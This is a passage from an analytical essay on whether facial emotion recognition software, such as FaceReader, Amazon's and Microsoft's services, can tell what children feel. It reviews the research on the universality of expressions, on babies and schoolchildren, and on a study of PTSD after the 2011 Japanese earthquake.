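People come much closer to the textbook expressions when they pose than when they feel the emotion. Barrett and colleagues discuss two studies in which students from seven countries, including Gabon, India and Japan, showed how they would express various emotions. Agreement with the predicted expressions was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. Yet in an earlier version of the meta-analysis, fear was the only emotion whose predicted face did not appear more often than chance when people felt it. People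 seem to share an idea of what a frightened face looks like, and software trained on posed faces learns that idea, even though frightened people, at least in these experiments, rarely made the face.

Some of the research on people born blind supports Ekman. A review by Dannyelle Valente and colleagues covers 21 studies, and the 13 published since 1980 formally coded facial movements. Blind and sighted people moved their faces in similar ways during emotional episodes, so these movements probably don't depend on copying other people's faces by sight, though blind people can still learn about expressions from conversation. Both groups, however, produced the predicted expressions with weak reliability at best. When researchers asked participants to pose negative emotions, the sighted ones came closer to the predicted expressions than the blind ones did.

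### Smiles for an audience

Many psychologists have taken the Duchenne smile, which combines AU6 with AU12, as the mark of genuine happiness. In two field studies, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues looked for it on the faces of judo fighters who had won a match and so ought to have been happy. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight smiles in the first study came while the fighter was interacting with somebody. Contact with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' later reports of happiness did.

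The comparison somewhat understates the effect of happiness on smiling, since winners presumably differ less in how happy they are than in whether anyone is watching them. But that doesn't explain why so few of them smiled at all. An older study similarly found that Olympic medallists smiled on the podium when they faced the crowd, but not while they waited behind the podium or when they turned towards a flag.

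These results fit the behavioural ecology view, which the psychologist Alan Fridlund developed and Crivelli has extended. On this view, facial movements evolved because they influence what other people do. A smile invites somebody to be friendly and a scowl warns them to back off, whatever the person making it feels. A fighter with nobody to influence has no reason to smile. If Fridlund is right, software that read every face perfectly would be measuring what children want from the people around them. That might be worth knowing, but a score such as "happiness: 0.96" appears to measure what a child feels.

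Fridlund's view does not easily explain why people make faces when they are alone, as students did when Ekman and Friesen filmed them with a hidden camera. Fridlund answers that people who are alone often imagine company. This answer has the same weakness as display rules, because it is hard to think of an observation that it could not explain.

If a child's smile depends partly on who is watching, a school needs to know who was watching to interpret it. But emotion services crop everyone else out of the picture before they analyse the face.

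### How a list of words produces agreement

Most of the evidence for universal expressions comes from asking people to name the emotion in a photograph, not from observing people as they feel emotions. A 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 87 such experiments with more than 22,000 participants. Depending on the emotion, between 72% and 93% of participants chose the expected answer for faces from their own culture, and between 58% and 88% did for faces from other cultures. But all except four of the experiments used forced choice, in which participants pick from a list of answers, and only four used spontaneous expressions.

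In 1994 the psychologist James Russell argued that forced choice, in which people pick an emotion word from a list, inflates agreement about what a face shows. People can rule out the wrong answers, and later experiments found that they favour words they have not used yet. They can also learn during the experiment which word is meant to go with which face. The list usually has only one pleasant emotion, so anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant can label the smiles correctly.

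The list also leaves out other things a face could mean. When Russell and James Carroll paired a scowling face with stories about determination or puzzlement, people called the face determined or puzzled. They called wide-eyed faces hopeful and gasping faces pained. Russell also showed that a restricted list can produce agreement on the wrong answer. When given certain words to choose from, people agreed that a frowning face showed fear.

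People agree less about which emotion a face shows when they choose their own words. Barrett and colleagues rated this agreement as weak for spontaneous expressions and moderate for posed ones. In a study across six languages, Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, who also worked on the Barrett review, asked people to label 35 facial configurations that the pair had found by searching millions of internet images. For the six faces closest to the textbook expressions, the most common emotion label and its synonyms made up between about 25% and 49% of answers. People also associated happiness with 17 configurations and anger with five.

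Ekman's defence is that the most common free answer was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. That is compatible with these figures, because an answer can be the most common even when most people gave a different one. The result is good evidence that the faces carry some shared meaning, but much weaker evidence that any particular viewer or label is right.

Ekman also replied to Russell in 1994. According to Barrett and colleagues, he said that words capture only part of the information in a face, and that expressions did not evolve to stand for particular words. He added that researchers had not agreed on how to score free answers and that emotion words are hard to translate. Barrett and colleagues respond that researchers can group synonyms and check translations, and that any study using emotion words has the same problem, including the forced-choice studies Ekman had relied on. In 1972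 he had written that people everywhere label these faces with the same six terms.

I think the point about evolution helps the theory, because a signal could be universal even if no language has an exact word for it. But it doesn't help justify an emotion service, which outputs only words with numbers attached.

Microsoft's service was also limited to the fixed list of emotions that its crowd workers had to choose from. People asked to describe a scowling face in their own words might call it determined, puzzled or hungry, but the service could not give any of those answers.

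### Faces in small-scale societies

The strongest test of universality uses people who have had little contact with outsiders. According to Barrett and colleagues, until 2008 the claim that people everywhere recognise the six emotions rested largely on three articles about four such groups. Researchers have since visited more places and used more varied methods. The table shows some of the review's ratings, which exclude happiness because it was nearly always the only pleasant option.

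| Society and year of publication | Task | People tested | Support for the predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fore, Papua New Guinea, 1969 | Match faces and words | 32 | None |
| Sadong, Borneo, 1969 | Match faces and words | 15 | Strong |
| Fore, Papua New Guinea, 1971 | Pick a face for a story | 189 adults, 130 children | Strong |
| Dani, New Guinea, 1972 | Pick a face for a story | 34 | Moderate |
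| Dioula, Burkina Faso, 2008 | Match faces and words | 39 | Weak |
| Mwani, Mozambique, 2016 | Match faces and words | 36 | None |
| Trobriand Islanders, Papua New Guinea, 2017 | Use own words | 32 | None |
| Hadza, Tanzania, 2018 | Use own words | 43 | None |
| Hadza, Tanzania, 2018 | Pick a face for a story | 54 | None |

The review's grade of "none" is harsher than it sounds because it includes studies in which people gave the expected answer more often than chance but also gave it for other faces. Maria Gendron and colleagues found that 65% of Hadza hunter-gatherers called a scowling face angry in their own words. The Hadza also often called frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry, so the review counts the result as no support. It would be fairer to say that they saw something unpleasant in all these faces.

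The story task supports the same conclusion. Hadza participants chose the expected face more often than chance only when the other face differed in pleasantness, such as a smile paired with a scowl. Those who had been to school or spoke Swahili chose the expected face more consistently, which is consistent with people learning the categories partly through contact with other cultures.

Crivelli and colleagues showed Trobriand Islanders photographs Ekman had taken of the Fore in everyday life. The islanders matched Ekman's emotion labels no better than chance, whether they answered in their own words or chose from a list of nine emotions. In other studies, Trobriand Islanders read the wide-eyed, gasping face, the textbook expression of fear, as a threat to attack. That comes close to the counterexample Ekman asked for in 1993, a face that two cultures read as different core emotions, although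 he also wanted about 70% agreement within each culture.

Some people don't treat faces as evidence of feelings. Himba and Hadza participants asked about a gasping face may say the person is looking at something. The early studies could easily have missed this. Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman among the Fore, later wrote that when people described an action, the researchers asked for an emotion word instead.

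Supporters of the theory can fairly answer that naming an expression and making one are different abilities. But Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a remote society, so Ekman's claim about what people's faces do remains untested where a test would be most informative.

These results trouble the theory more than they trouble the software. A link between smiling and happiness that everyone in one country had learned would be just as useful to a school there as one that evolution had produced, provided that it was strong enough. (Whether the software works equally well for pupils from different ethnic groups is a separate problem.)

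### Hidden feelings, mild feelings and poor measurements

Supporters of basic-emotion theory have several explanations for the low rates of co-occurrence, one of which is that people may have followed display rules and suppressed their scowls in front of the experimenter. This protects the theory, but a camera would miss suppressed anger just as it would miss anger that never produces a scowl. Very young children have not yet learned to hide what they feel, so they should be a good test of this explanation, but their faces do not follow the predicted pattern closely either.

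The weakness of laboratory emotions does not seem to fully explain the low reliability. The review finds reliability just as low in natural settings, and the judo winners were also studied outside the laboratory. A film clip may produce only slight irritation, and perhaps the full expression appears only in a rage. The positive correlation between intensity of feeling and intensity of expression is consistent with this. But if mild feelings rarely show, a classroom camera will miss most of them, and an ordinary lesson contains far more mild irritation than rage.

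A third possibility is that the experiments measured emotion badly. Errors in either measure pull a correlation towards zero, and the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Expert FACS coders reach about 0.80 for individual action units. If self-reports of emotion had a reliability of 0.60, which is only a guess, the observed 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43. That would be a considerably better result for the theory, but it would still leave more than 80% of the variation in expression unexplained.

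Barrett and colleagues agree that the measurements are a problem. They report that no bodily signal identifies anger. Skin conductance, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry. Researchers therefore depend on self-reports or on their own assumptions about what a situation makes people feel. This somewhat weakens the critics' negative findings, but it also means that a company cannot rely on a sensor to prove that its scores match what children feel.

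The most thorough reply is to change the theory. In 2017 Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. Keltner and Monroy's families of varied expressions are part of the same revision. Barrett and colleagues complain that researchers often concede this variety but still test one standard face per emotion. The revised theory is consistent with most of the evidence in the review, but only because it no longer makes the prediction that the software relies on.

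A company could defend its software by measuring specificity in the setting where a school wants to use it. It could record pupils during ordinary lessons, ask them at random moments what they were feeling, and count how often they scowled when they were not angry. If they did so 1% of the time, a scowl could be useful evidence of anger even though most angry pupils never scowled.

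## The case for a narrower claim: software measures expressions, not feelings

A company that claims only to detect scowls does not have to show how often scowling pupils are angry. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch argues that most products sold as emotion recognition detect expressions at best, because they were trained on actors' poses or onlookers' judgements. He calls the attempt to read feelings from a face without context "quixotic". But he opposes banning the technology, because expressions carry useful information even when they don't match a feeling.

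His main example is a large study, supported by Affectiva, in which facial reactions to advertisements predicted whether people liked them and, somewhat less well, whether they intended to buy the product. The predictions worked best for advertisements meant to be funny, and when the model also included the type of product and the viewer's country. Only 17% of the video frames showed any expression, so the method needed a panel of people watching the same advertisement and could not show what one viewer thought. The researchers tested directly whether facial reactions predicted liking, so they did not have to assume that a smile means joy.

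Software also saves a lot of work. Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Automated measurement of infant and mother Duchenne facial expressions*, filmed 40 babies and their mothers. Expert coders analysed the first 30 seconds of each two-minute episode, while the software analysed the whole episode. The two methods gave similar results. In *Using computer vision and machine learning to automate facial coding*, researchers ran software on 4,648 recordings of 125 people and found that its ratings of positive and negative expression corresponded strongly to those of highly trained coders. The researchers could also identify which facial movements an individual coder relied on.

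### Microsoft's withdrawal

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft closed emotion inference in its Face API to new customers and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft said its work with internal and outside researchers had raised questions about privacy, the lack of consensus on what "emotions" are, and whether the link between expression and emotional state holds across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also feared that customers could use emotion scores to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

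These reasons are largely the same as the critics'. They concern what an expression reveals, not how well the network names expressions, so Microsoft could have kept the scores and relabelled them as expressions. Instead, it retired them, along with its smile score and its estimates of age and gender. It kept facial landmarks, the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth, so a customer could presumably still build a crude smile detector.

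Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and kept the capability for products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people with impaired vision. The narrower claim is enough to justify this use, even though the link between faces and feelings is no stronger for blind users. A blind person in a conversation may want to know what a sighted person would see in the other person's face, and Microsoft had trained its network to predict roughly that.

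### What the other providers now claim

Amazon has made both broader and narrower claims about its facial recognition service. In August 2019 it announced better "emotion detection" and "a new emotion: 'Fear'", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says its facial recognition tech can now detect fear* (2019). In an older version of its documentation, preserved in Hackage's *Amazonka.Rekognition.Types.Emotion*, Amazon wrote that the service judged only the physical appearance of a face. Amazon now calls the output a "prediction of an emotion" based on facial expressions. Both versions of the documentation warn against treating the output as a measure of a person's internal state, and give the example of someone who pretends to be sad.

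At launch, Google (2015) said its service "detects faces with associated emotions". Google Cloud's *Detect faces* still lists "emotional state" among the available facial attributes, along with whether a person is wearing headwear.

Noldus makes the narrower claim when it states that FaceReader does not distinguish between acted and felt expressions, and that it detects happiness where people would see a happy face. But in the same document Noldus defines valence, a score calculated from the expressions, as showing whether a person's "overall emotional state" is positive or negative. In *Facts about FaceReader and automated facial expression analysis* (2023), Noldus says that FaceReader cannot read minds and that its results need context and human interpretation, but also that the software helps to provide "a quick and objective assessment of emotions".

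In iMotions' *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, Affectiva says its detectors' scores rise from 0 to 100 as an expression appears and intensifies. Its valence score, however, is supposed to measure how positive or negative the person's "experience" is. Similarly, Gratch noticed that Affectiva promised in its marketing to reveal how viewers feel, but explained in its documentation that the algorithm imitates what observers would say about a face. iMotions says it measures muscle movements "to infer emotional states".

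BLUESKEYE AI, a British company, is more consistent. It sells a measure of "apparent emotion" and says it does not infer what a person experiences.

### Testing the claim on babies

Babies are a good test of the narrower claim because they can't say how they feel, and researchers already spend many hours coding their faces by hand. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* (Zaharieva, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) tested Baby FaceReader 9, the infant version of Noldus' software, on home videos of 58 babies. Most of the babies took part at both four and eight months. At each age, the baby faced its mother, its father and an unfamiliar woman for about two minutes each.

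Trained students had labelled the babies' expressions throughout the 289 videos as positive (a smile, with or without raised cheeks), negative (a frown or a cry-face) or neutral (neither). Unlike the software, the students could hear the sound and see the adult. The researchers compared the students' labels with the software's output 15 times per second, which gave them 430,332 usable moments.

They reported the results mainly as the area under the curve (AUC). The curve in question plots the share of smiles a detector finds against its share of false alarms, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one moment with a smile and one without at random, and the AUC is the probability that the software gives the higher score to the smile, with a tie counting as half:

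$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{smile}} > s_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{smile}} = s_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose three smiling faces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two faces that aren't smiling score 0.5 and 0.2. Matching each smiling face with each of the other two makes six pairs. The smiling face scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

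| Task | FaceReader's valence score | Best single movement | Second human coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive against all other faces | 0.81 | 0.86 (smile, AU12) | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Negative against neutral faces | 0.58 | 0.79 (lowered brow) | 0.97 |

(The human figures come from the 15% of videos that two people coded. The coders compared positive faces with neutral and negative ones separately, hence the range.)

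The valence score, which combines several facial movements, is the closest the product comes to measuring emotion. It barely distinguished unhappy-looking babies from neutral ones, and for positive faces a smile detector alone did better. Zaharieva and colleagues partly blame the shortage of negative faces, which made up less than 5% of the data. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the brow detector did much better on the same faces.

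The formula is probably part of the problem. For negative expressions it averages six movements, including stretched lips and closed eyes, so a baby who lowers its brow at an intensity of 0.6 and moves nothing else scores only 0.1. Parted lips count towards both positive and negative valence. Combinations of movements that should have signalled distress also failed. A lowered brow with a pout predicted that the coders had called the face neutral.

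The result for smiles supports the claim that software can measure a movement. It does not show whether the babies were happy, because the coders defined a positive face as a smiling one. Noldus reported the mixed results fairly in *Using Baby FaceReader for automated analysis of infant emotions* (2024), but opened the article by asking readers to imagine understanding babies' "unspoken emotions and needs".

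*Facial affect and arousal as a complement to gaze measures*, a later study of how infants perceive speech, followed the advice to use single movements. It added the smile and brow scores to its analysis because of this validation, but named them "positive affect" and "negative affect", which refer to feelings rather than facial movements.

Noldus sells Baby FaceReader in a package that costs $9,000 before tax. In *Evaluating Open-Source Solutions for Computerized Inference of Infant Facial Affect*, Trinhammer and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar results from PyAFAR, an open-source program that detects nine action units in infants. Human coders had labelled three minutes of video, frame by frame, for each of 71 four-month-olds. The researchers trained a second program to predict those labels from PyAFAR's output.

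PyAFAR's AUC was 0.78 for positive against neutral faces and 0.76 for positive against negative ones. Baby FaceReader's valence score had reached 0.82 and 0.79 on the same comparisons. Trinhammer and colleagues consider the two tools' performance essentially equal after allowing for differences between the studies, and they suggest that PyAFAR could improve by covering more movements of the forehead and mouth. Training on the right age group also helps, since the infant detectors in *Infant AFAR* outperformed a tool trained on adults.

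### How far to trust a count of smiles

At the threshold that best separated positive from neutral faces, the smile detector found 73% of the positive moments and wrongly flagged 17% of the neutral ones. Neutral moments were about twice as common, so roughly a third of the detected smiles were faces that the coders had called neutral. An AUC of 0.86 therefore does not mean that 86% of the detected smiles are real.

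Errors of this kind matter less for comparing groups, provided that they are equally common in each. If a share $p$ of the moments in a group are smiles and the rest are neutral, the software will report a share of

$$0.73\,p + 0.17\,(1-p) = 0.17 + 0.56\,p$$

A true difference of ten percentage points between two groups then shows up as 5.6 points. The software understates the difference but gets its direction right, and a researcher can make up for the lost precision by filming more children.

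Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, and the baby study contains an example. The software could not analyse 6% of the moments at four months and 26% at eight months, probably because older babies move their heads more. Human coders lost less than 1%. The software also failed more often on neutral faces than on smiling ones. By the coders' labels, babies smiled 26% of the time at four months and 31% at eight months. Among only the moments the software could process, the same labels give 27% and 36%. The missing moments therefore raise the apparent increase from five percentage points to nine, even without any mislabelling by the software.

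Gratch lists several other causes of false differences. Camera height affects how surprised a face appears to the software, so a taller group may seem to react differently. A mouth saying "cheese" looks like a smile in a single frame, so a class that talks more may seem to smile more. Results also depend on the program. *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale*, which iMotions published, compared Affectiva's engine with two open-source tools on 7,805 videos. Affectiva's average AUC for 13 action units was about 19 to 23 percentage points higher. iMotions has a commercial interest in that result, but such a large gap suggests that researchers should not compare smile counts from different programs.

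So the software can be useful for research on groups, but researchers need to film everyone under the same conditions, report how many frames they lost, and code a sample by hand, which Zaharieva and colleagues also recommend.

### When the field is called "sadness"

A program that uses Amazon's service receives the word "SAD" and a number, and a teacher who sees that result on a screen may never see the disclaimer in the documentation. Google's output has fields named "joyLikelihood" and "sorrowLikelihood". Soon after Google's launch, the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, wrote in *Emotions From Images* that the service could pick out people who were happy or unhappy about an event. *Face Emotion Detection*, a demonstration from the British education technology body Jisc, uses Amazon's service and presents it as an attempt to determine human emotions, though Jisc mentions the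 ethical concerns. A busy teacher is unlikely to read the labels more cautiously than these two organisations, which both know a good deal about technology.

Providers could rename a field such as "sad" to "viewers would probably say sad". That would be more accurate, but it still assumes that viewers agree. *When human coders and machines disagree on the meaning of facial affect* reports a study in which people labelled states such as delight, confusion and boredom in videos. Agreement was high when the labellers saw a person's full 30 minutes, but fell below chance when they saw only eight-second clips. Without context, viewers may have no shared judgement for the software to predict.

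Reporting only a movement, such as "lip corners raised" or "brow lowered", is safer still, but users can add the emotion themselves. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* measured action units with a free program, then treated raised cheeks and lip corners as a sign of satisfaction, and four movements associated with anger, including a lowered brow, as a sign of concentration. Researchers who agree on how far a brow has moved can still disagree about what it means. Noldus links a lowered brow and tightened eyelids to confusion, and the infant studies count a lowered brow as negative affect.

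Neutral names do have the advantage of making the inference from expression to emotion visible. A parent who reads that a school treats lowered brows as anger can ask why, whereas "anger: 0.8" looks like a finding. The EU's AI Act also applies according to how an expression is used rather than what it is called. According to Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a smile or frown is not an emotion under the Act unless someone uses it to identify or infer one.

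Counting smiles is enough to answer some questions. For example, a psychologist may want to know whether babies smile more at their parents than at strangers. But teachers usually want to know how children feel, such as who is upset or whether the class enjoyed the lesson.

Suppose a teacher uses software to count smiles to find out whether pupils prefer group work to silent reading. Pupils will probably smile more during group work, but they might do so even if they enjoyed both activities equally, since judo winners smiled mainly when they were interacting with someone. To rule this out, the teacher would have to ask some pupils in both kinds of lesson how much they were enjoying it, and check whether their smiles matched their answers. For a single class, it would be easier to ask every pupil than to count smiles.

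## Whether children's faces show what they feel

Adults often feel an emotion without making the expected face. Small children have had little practice at hiding their feelings, so their faces might be a better guide to what they feel than adults' faces are. Researchers have tested this by filming children in situations that should produce a known emotion, asking them how they felt, or doing both.

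### Babies

Barrett and colleagues consider babies a valuable test because babies can't deliberately hide or fake an emotion. In 1983, Joseph Campos and two colleagues gave babies a cookie, then took it away and left it in sight but out of reach. The babies scowled after the cookie was taken away but not while it was in their mouths, and the researchers concluded that babies can express anger, as basic-emotion theory predicts. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody had shown the babies were angry rather than confused or generally distressed.

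Campos later changed his mind. In *Do Infants Show Distinct Negative Facial Expressions for Fear and Anger?* (2007), he, the developmental psychologist Linda Camras and several colleagues filmed 11-month-olds from European American, Chinese and Japanese families. One procedure was meant to frustrate the babies mildly and another to frighten them. The babies' bodily behavior differed between the two, which suggests that the procedures worked, but their faces did not show distinct expressions for anger and fear. The team came to see lowered brows, pressed lips and a fixed stare as signs of distress in general.

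Observers can easily read distress into a face. In their review, Barrett and colleagues describe an ultrasound study of fetuses at 20 weeks, in which researchers called knitted brows an expression of distress. But the mothers were resting, the scan was brief and harmless, and the same fetuses also smiled. Barrett and colleagues grade both reliability and specificity as "unsupported" for newborns, infants and toddlers. This is their lowest grade and corresponds to rates below 20%.

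Supporters of basic-emotion theory can reply that distinct expressions may emerge as babies mature. Older children are therefore a fairer test, although they have begun to learn when to hide what they feel.

### From kindergarten to the age of nine

Gaspar and Esteves (2012), in *Preschooler's faces in spontaneous emotional contexts*, recorded three-year-olds during ordinary kindergarten activities and compared their faces with the textbook adult expressions. Most of the individual facial movements belonged to the expected expression, but complete expressions, with every characteristic movement, were rare for every emotion except joy.

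This result fits the theory better than the one for babies, but it is a problem for software because a single movement can belong to several emotions. For example, a lowered brow is part of the textbook expressions of anger, sadness and fear.

Kindergarten life may be too mild to produce full expressions. Ethics committees don't let researchers terrify children for a study, but some parents have posted videos of their children being frightened. *Faces in the wild* (2020) analysed 60 such YouTube videos, in which children aged four to seven play an online maze game and a frightening face suddenly fills the screen. Students rated the children's emotions from their non-facial behaviour, and coders separately recorded their facial movements. The students' ratings were highest for fear and surprise, and the children also made more fear and surprise expressions than expressions of anger, joy or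 other emotions. Still, fewer than half of the children produced a textbook expression. Even that figure may be too high, because parents are presumably more likely to post dramatic reactions.

A conversation is closer to what happens in school. Castro, Camras, Halberstadt and Shuster (2018), in *Children's Prototypic Facial Expressions During Emotion-Eliciting Conversations With Their Mothers*, filmed 120 children aged seven to nine while they talked with their mothers, and obtained emotion ratings for 441 episodes. The children reported their own emotions, observers judged the children's emotions from their nonverbal behaviour, and coders trained in FACS recorded the facial movements. The researchers then asked two questions about each emotion:

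- Did children make more of the angry expression, for example, in angry episodes than in other episodes?
- Within angry episodes, did they make more of the angry expression than of other expressions?

Children showed joyful expressions more in joyful episodes than in other episodes, and during joyful episodes they showed them more than other expressions. For anger, fear and sadness, both results were reversed. Children showed each of these expressions more in episodes that involved some other emotion, and in the matching episodes they showed it less than other expressions. Even a program that identified every expression correctly would therefore have been a poor way to determine which of these children were angry or sad.

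The observers did much better. Their judgements corresponded significantly to the children's own reports for joy, anger, fear and sadness, though not for surprise. So the observers recognised the children's negative feelings from behaviour other than the textbook expressions.

Sometimes a face shows one negative emotion while the child reports another. Dys and Malti (2016) asked 242 children aged four, eight and twelve to imagine doing something wrong in six everyday situations. Children who reported more guilt showed more fear on their faces, and those who reported more anger showed more sadness. This may be because the face reacts at once while the child reports a feeling after some thought, in which case both measures could be right about different moments. But a teacher who received the label "sad" would still comfort a child who would say they were angry.

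Other evidence is more favourable. In a thesis, Campion (2013) showed children film clips intended to make them anxious, sad or happy, and measured their heart rate, facial behaviour and self-reported emotion. The children were more likely to show the facial emotion that fitted the clip than a different one. They were also more likely to report the intended emotion after the frightening and happy clips, but the results for the sad clip were mixed. Clips like these are chosen to produce one clear emotion at a time, so a match between face and feeling is easier to find than when a child is talking with their mother.

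Across these studies, the evidence that children's faces show what they feel is strongest for joy. It is much weaker for anger, sadness and fear, the emotions a school worried about a pupil would most want to detect.

### How children learn to manage their faces

In 1984 the psychologist Carolyn Saarni ran an experiment much like Ekman's example of the unwanted present. Children of about six, eight and ten received an attractive present for helping an adult, and later a dull baby toy. The younger children, especially the boys, were more likely to show their disappointment, while the older ones, especially the girls, more often managed to look pleased.

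By age seven, some children can keep a straight face under pressure. In *Deceit and facial expression in children*, Gadea, Aliño and colleagues (2015) filmed four seven-year-old girls telling true and false stories about their lives. A man they did not know pointed a camera at them and told them that the performance was very important for their parents. The researchers ran FaceReader on the clips and sorted them into neutral and emotional ones. When 104 students tried to spot the lies, they caught 85% of those told with an emotional face but only 46% of those told with a neutral face, which is slightly below chance.

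These percentages are rough because they come from only twelve clips of four girls. The individual scores are more informative. FaceReader scored one girl as 67.5% happy while she told a false story, and a different girl as 53.5% happy while she told another. Nobody asked the girls how they felt. They may have enjoyed making things up, but many people also smile when a stranger with a camera makes them nervous. More than 80% of the students recognised each of these stories as a lie despite the smiles.

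As children grow up, they get better at holding back expressions and at producing them for other people's benefit. Basic-emotion theory and Fridlund's behavioural ecology view explain this differently, but in both accounts facial expressions depend on the audience.

### A classroom full of peers

Ekman and Friesen's Japanese students changed their expressions when one scientist was present. Pupils may have more reason to change theirs, because they sit with a teacher and perhaps 25 classmates, most of whom they will see again the next day.

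Janice Zeman and Judy Garber (1996) asked children in the first, third and fifth grades about anger, sadness and pain. The children said they controlled their expressions more in front of peers than with their mother or father or when alone. Their main reason for controlling them was that they expected a bad reaction. Younger children also reported showing anger and sadness more often than older ones did. The study relied on children's own accounts rather than recordings of their faces, but its findings fit Saarni's observations.

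This makes comparisons between year groups risky. Suppose five-year-olds and eleven-year-olds are angry equally often, but the five-year-olds scowl during 30% of their angry moments and the eleven-year-olds during 10%. If the children scowled only when angry, software that detected every scowl would report three times as much anger in the younger class. A head teacher might wrongly conclude that pupils become calmer as they move up the school, when in fact they just show their anger less often.

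Children can also show emotions they don't feel because others are watching. If a class laughs at a joke about one boy, he may laugh along because looking hurt would make the teasing worse. The software would give him a high happiness score even though he feels hurt.

Despite these effects, a child's face may sometimes show what the child feels in a classroom, such as when the child is absorbed in a book and forgets that others are there, or when an emotion is very strong. But the software cannot distinguish these moments from the rest.

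### The earthquake study

*Association between facial expression and PTSD symptoms among young children* (Fujiwara, Mizuki and colleagues, 2015) is one of the few studies to compare a commercial product's scores directly with children's own reports. The study grew out of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan and examined whether FaceReader could help assess emotional numbing, a reduced ability to feel or express emotion. Numbing is a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that is difficult to assess in young children through questions.

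The children came from two preschools in a coastal city about 150 km from the epicentre, and were six to eight years old when they took part. Each watched two minutes of clouds, mountains and flowers, then two minutes of the television comedy *Mr. Bean*, while a camera on top of the laptop filmed their faces. The children rated their feelings from 0 to 5, and their caregivers answered a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms.

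Because Noldus had validated FaceReader mainly on adults, the researchers first tried it on a comparison group of children, reported as nine, who had not been through the disaster. Its readings agreed almost perfectly with the children's ratings. Among 25 children who had been exposed to trauma, the researchers detected no agreement between the two.

| Child's rating and FaceReader score | Comparison group | Trauma-exposed children |
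|---|---|---|
| Amusement and neutral face | −0.94 | 0.16 |
| Happiness and happy face | 0.98 | −0.27 |
| Sadness and sad face | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.98 between a camera's readings and a child's feelings would be extraordinarily high, given that the adult meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.30 between feeling and expression. But the reported p-values are not consistent with a group of nine.

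A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if the two quantities are unrelated. It depends only on the correlation and the number of children. For $n$ children and normally distributed scores, the chance distribution of the correlation $r$ is

$$f(r) \propto (1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

With four children the exponent is zero, so every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely by chance, and the p-value is $1-|r|$. With nine children, correlations near 1 are much rarer by chance, so their p-values should be tiny.

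| Correlation | Reported p | Expected p with 4 children | Expected p with 9 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | 0.063 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |

All three reported values match those for four children to within rounding, and none is close to the value for nine. The values for three or five children also fit poorly. A likely explanation is that nine children took part but only four had usable data. This is plausible because 12 of the 35 children in the main experiment lacked a usable recording of one film or the other.

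Four children are too few to validate anything. Even if the scores meet the usual statistical assumptions, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.98 runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The intervals for the other two correlations include zero.

The result for the 25 exposed children is more informative. For happiness, the interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.14, which excludes even the modest adult figure of 0.30. Trauma may be the reason. If numbing separates what children feel from what their faces do, the correlation should disappear in these children. But the study cannot show this without a proper comparison group, because six-year-olds who had never seen a tsunami might have produced the same result.

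FaceReader labelled the children's faces happy 10% of the time during the nature film and 24% during the comedy, *Mr. Bean*. Their average rating of amusement also rose, from 3.09 to 3.91. However, the two measures did not agree on which children found the comedy funny.

FaceReader also labelled the children's faces sad for 36% of the nature film. The film showed mountains and flowers, and the researchers had deliberately left out waves and the sea. It is hard to believe that this footage saddened the children for that long. It is at least as plausible that the software labelled resting or attentive faces as sad.

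The main finding was that children with more PTSD symptoms showed more neutral faces during the comedy (p = 0.049), which Fujiwara and colleagues see as a sign of numbing. The same children looked sad less often, which the researchers call somewhat paradoxical, and showed no difference in happy faces. Because the study had only 23 children and tested three expressions, a p-value of 0.049 justifies little more than repeating the experiment.

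### What to check a child's face against

These correlations may be weak because the children's reports are inaccurate. A six-year-old who circles a 4 for amusement may be trying to please the researcher, or may already have forgotten the film. If so, FaceReader could measure the child's feelings correctly and still not match the child's report.

Young children also lack words for many emotions. Sherri Widen and James Russell found that two-year-olds tend to call every emotion "happy". Children next add a word for sadness or anger, and they start using words for fear, surprise and disgust at around four or five. Even then, they may not use the words correctly. Riddell, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) report in *Age-Related Changes in Emotion Recognition Across Childhood* that children asked to supply their own labels consistently identify smiles from about the age of two, and angry and sad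 faces from about three. They do not correctly label the wrinkled nose of disgust until about nine, and they often still confuse it with anger.

Riddell and colleagues analysed 129 studies of 31,101 children aged two to twelve and found that children got better at recognising every basic emotion as they grew up. Happiness was the easiest to recognise, and fear and disgust were the hardest. These studies tested how well children read other people, so they are only indirect evidence about self-report, although a child who has no word for disgust can't report it.

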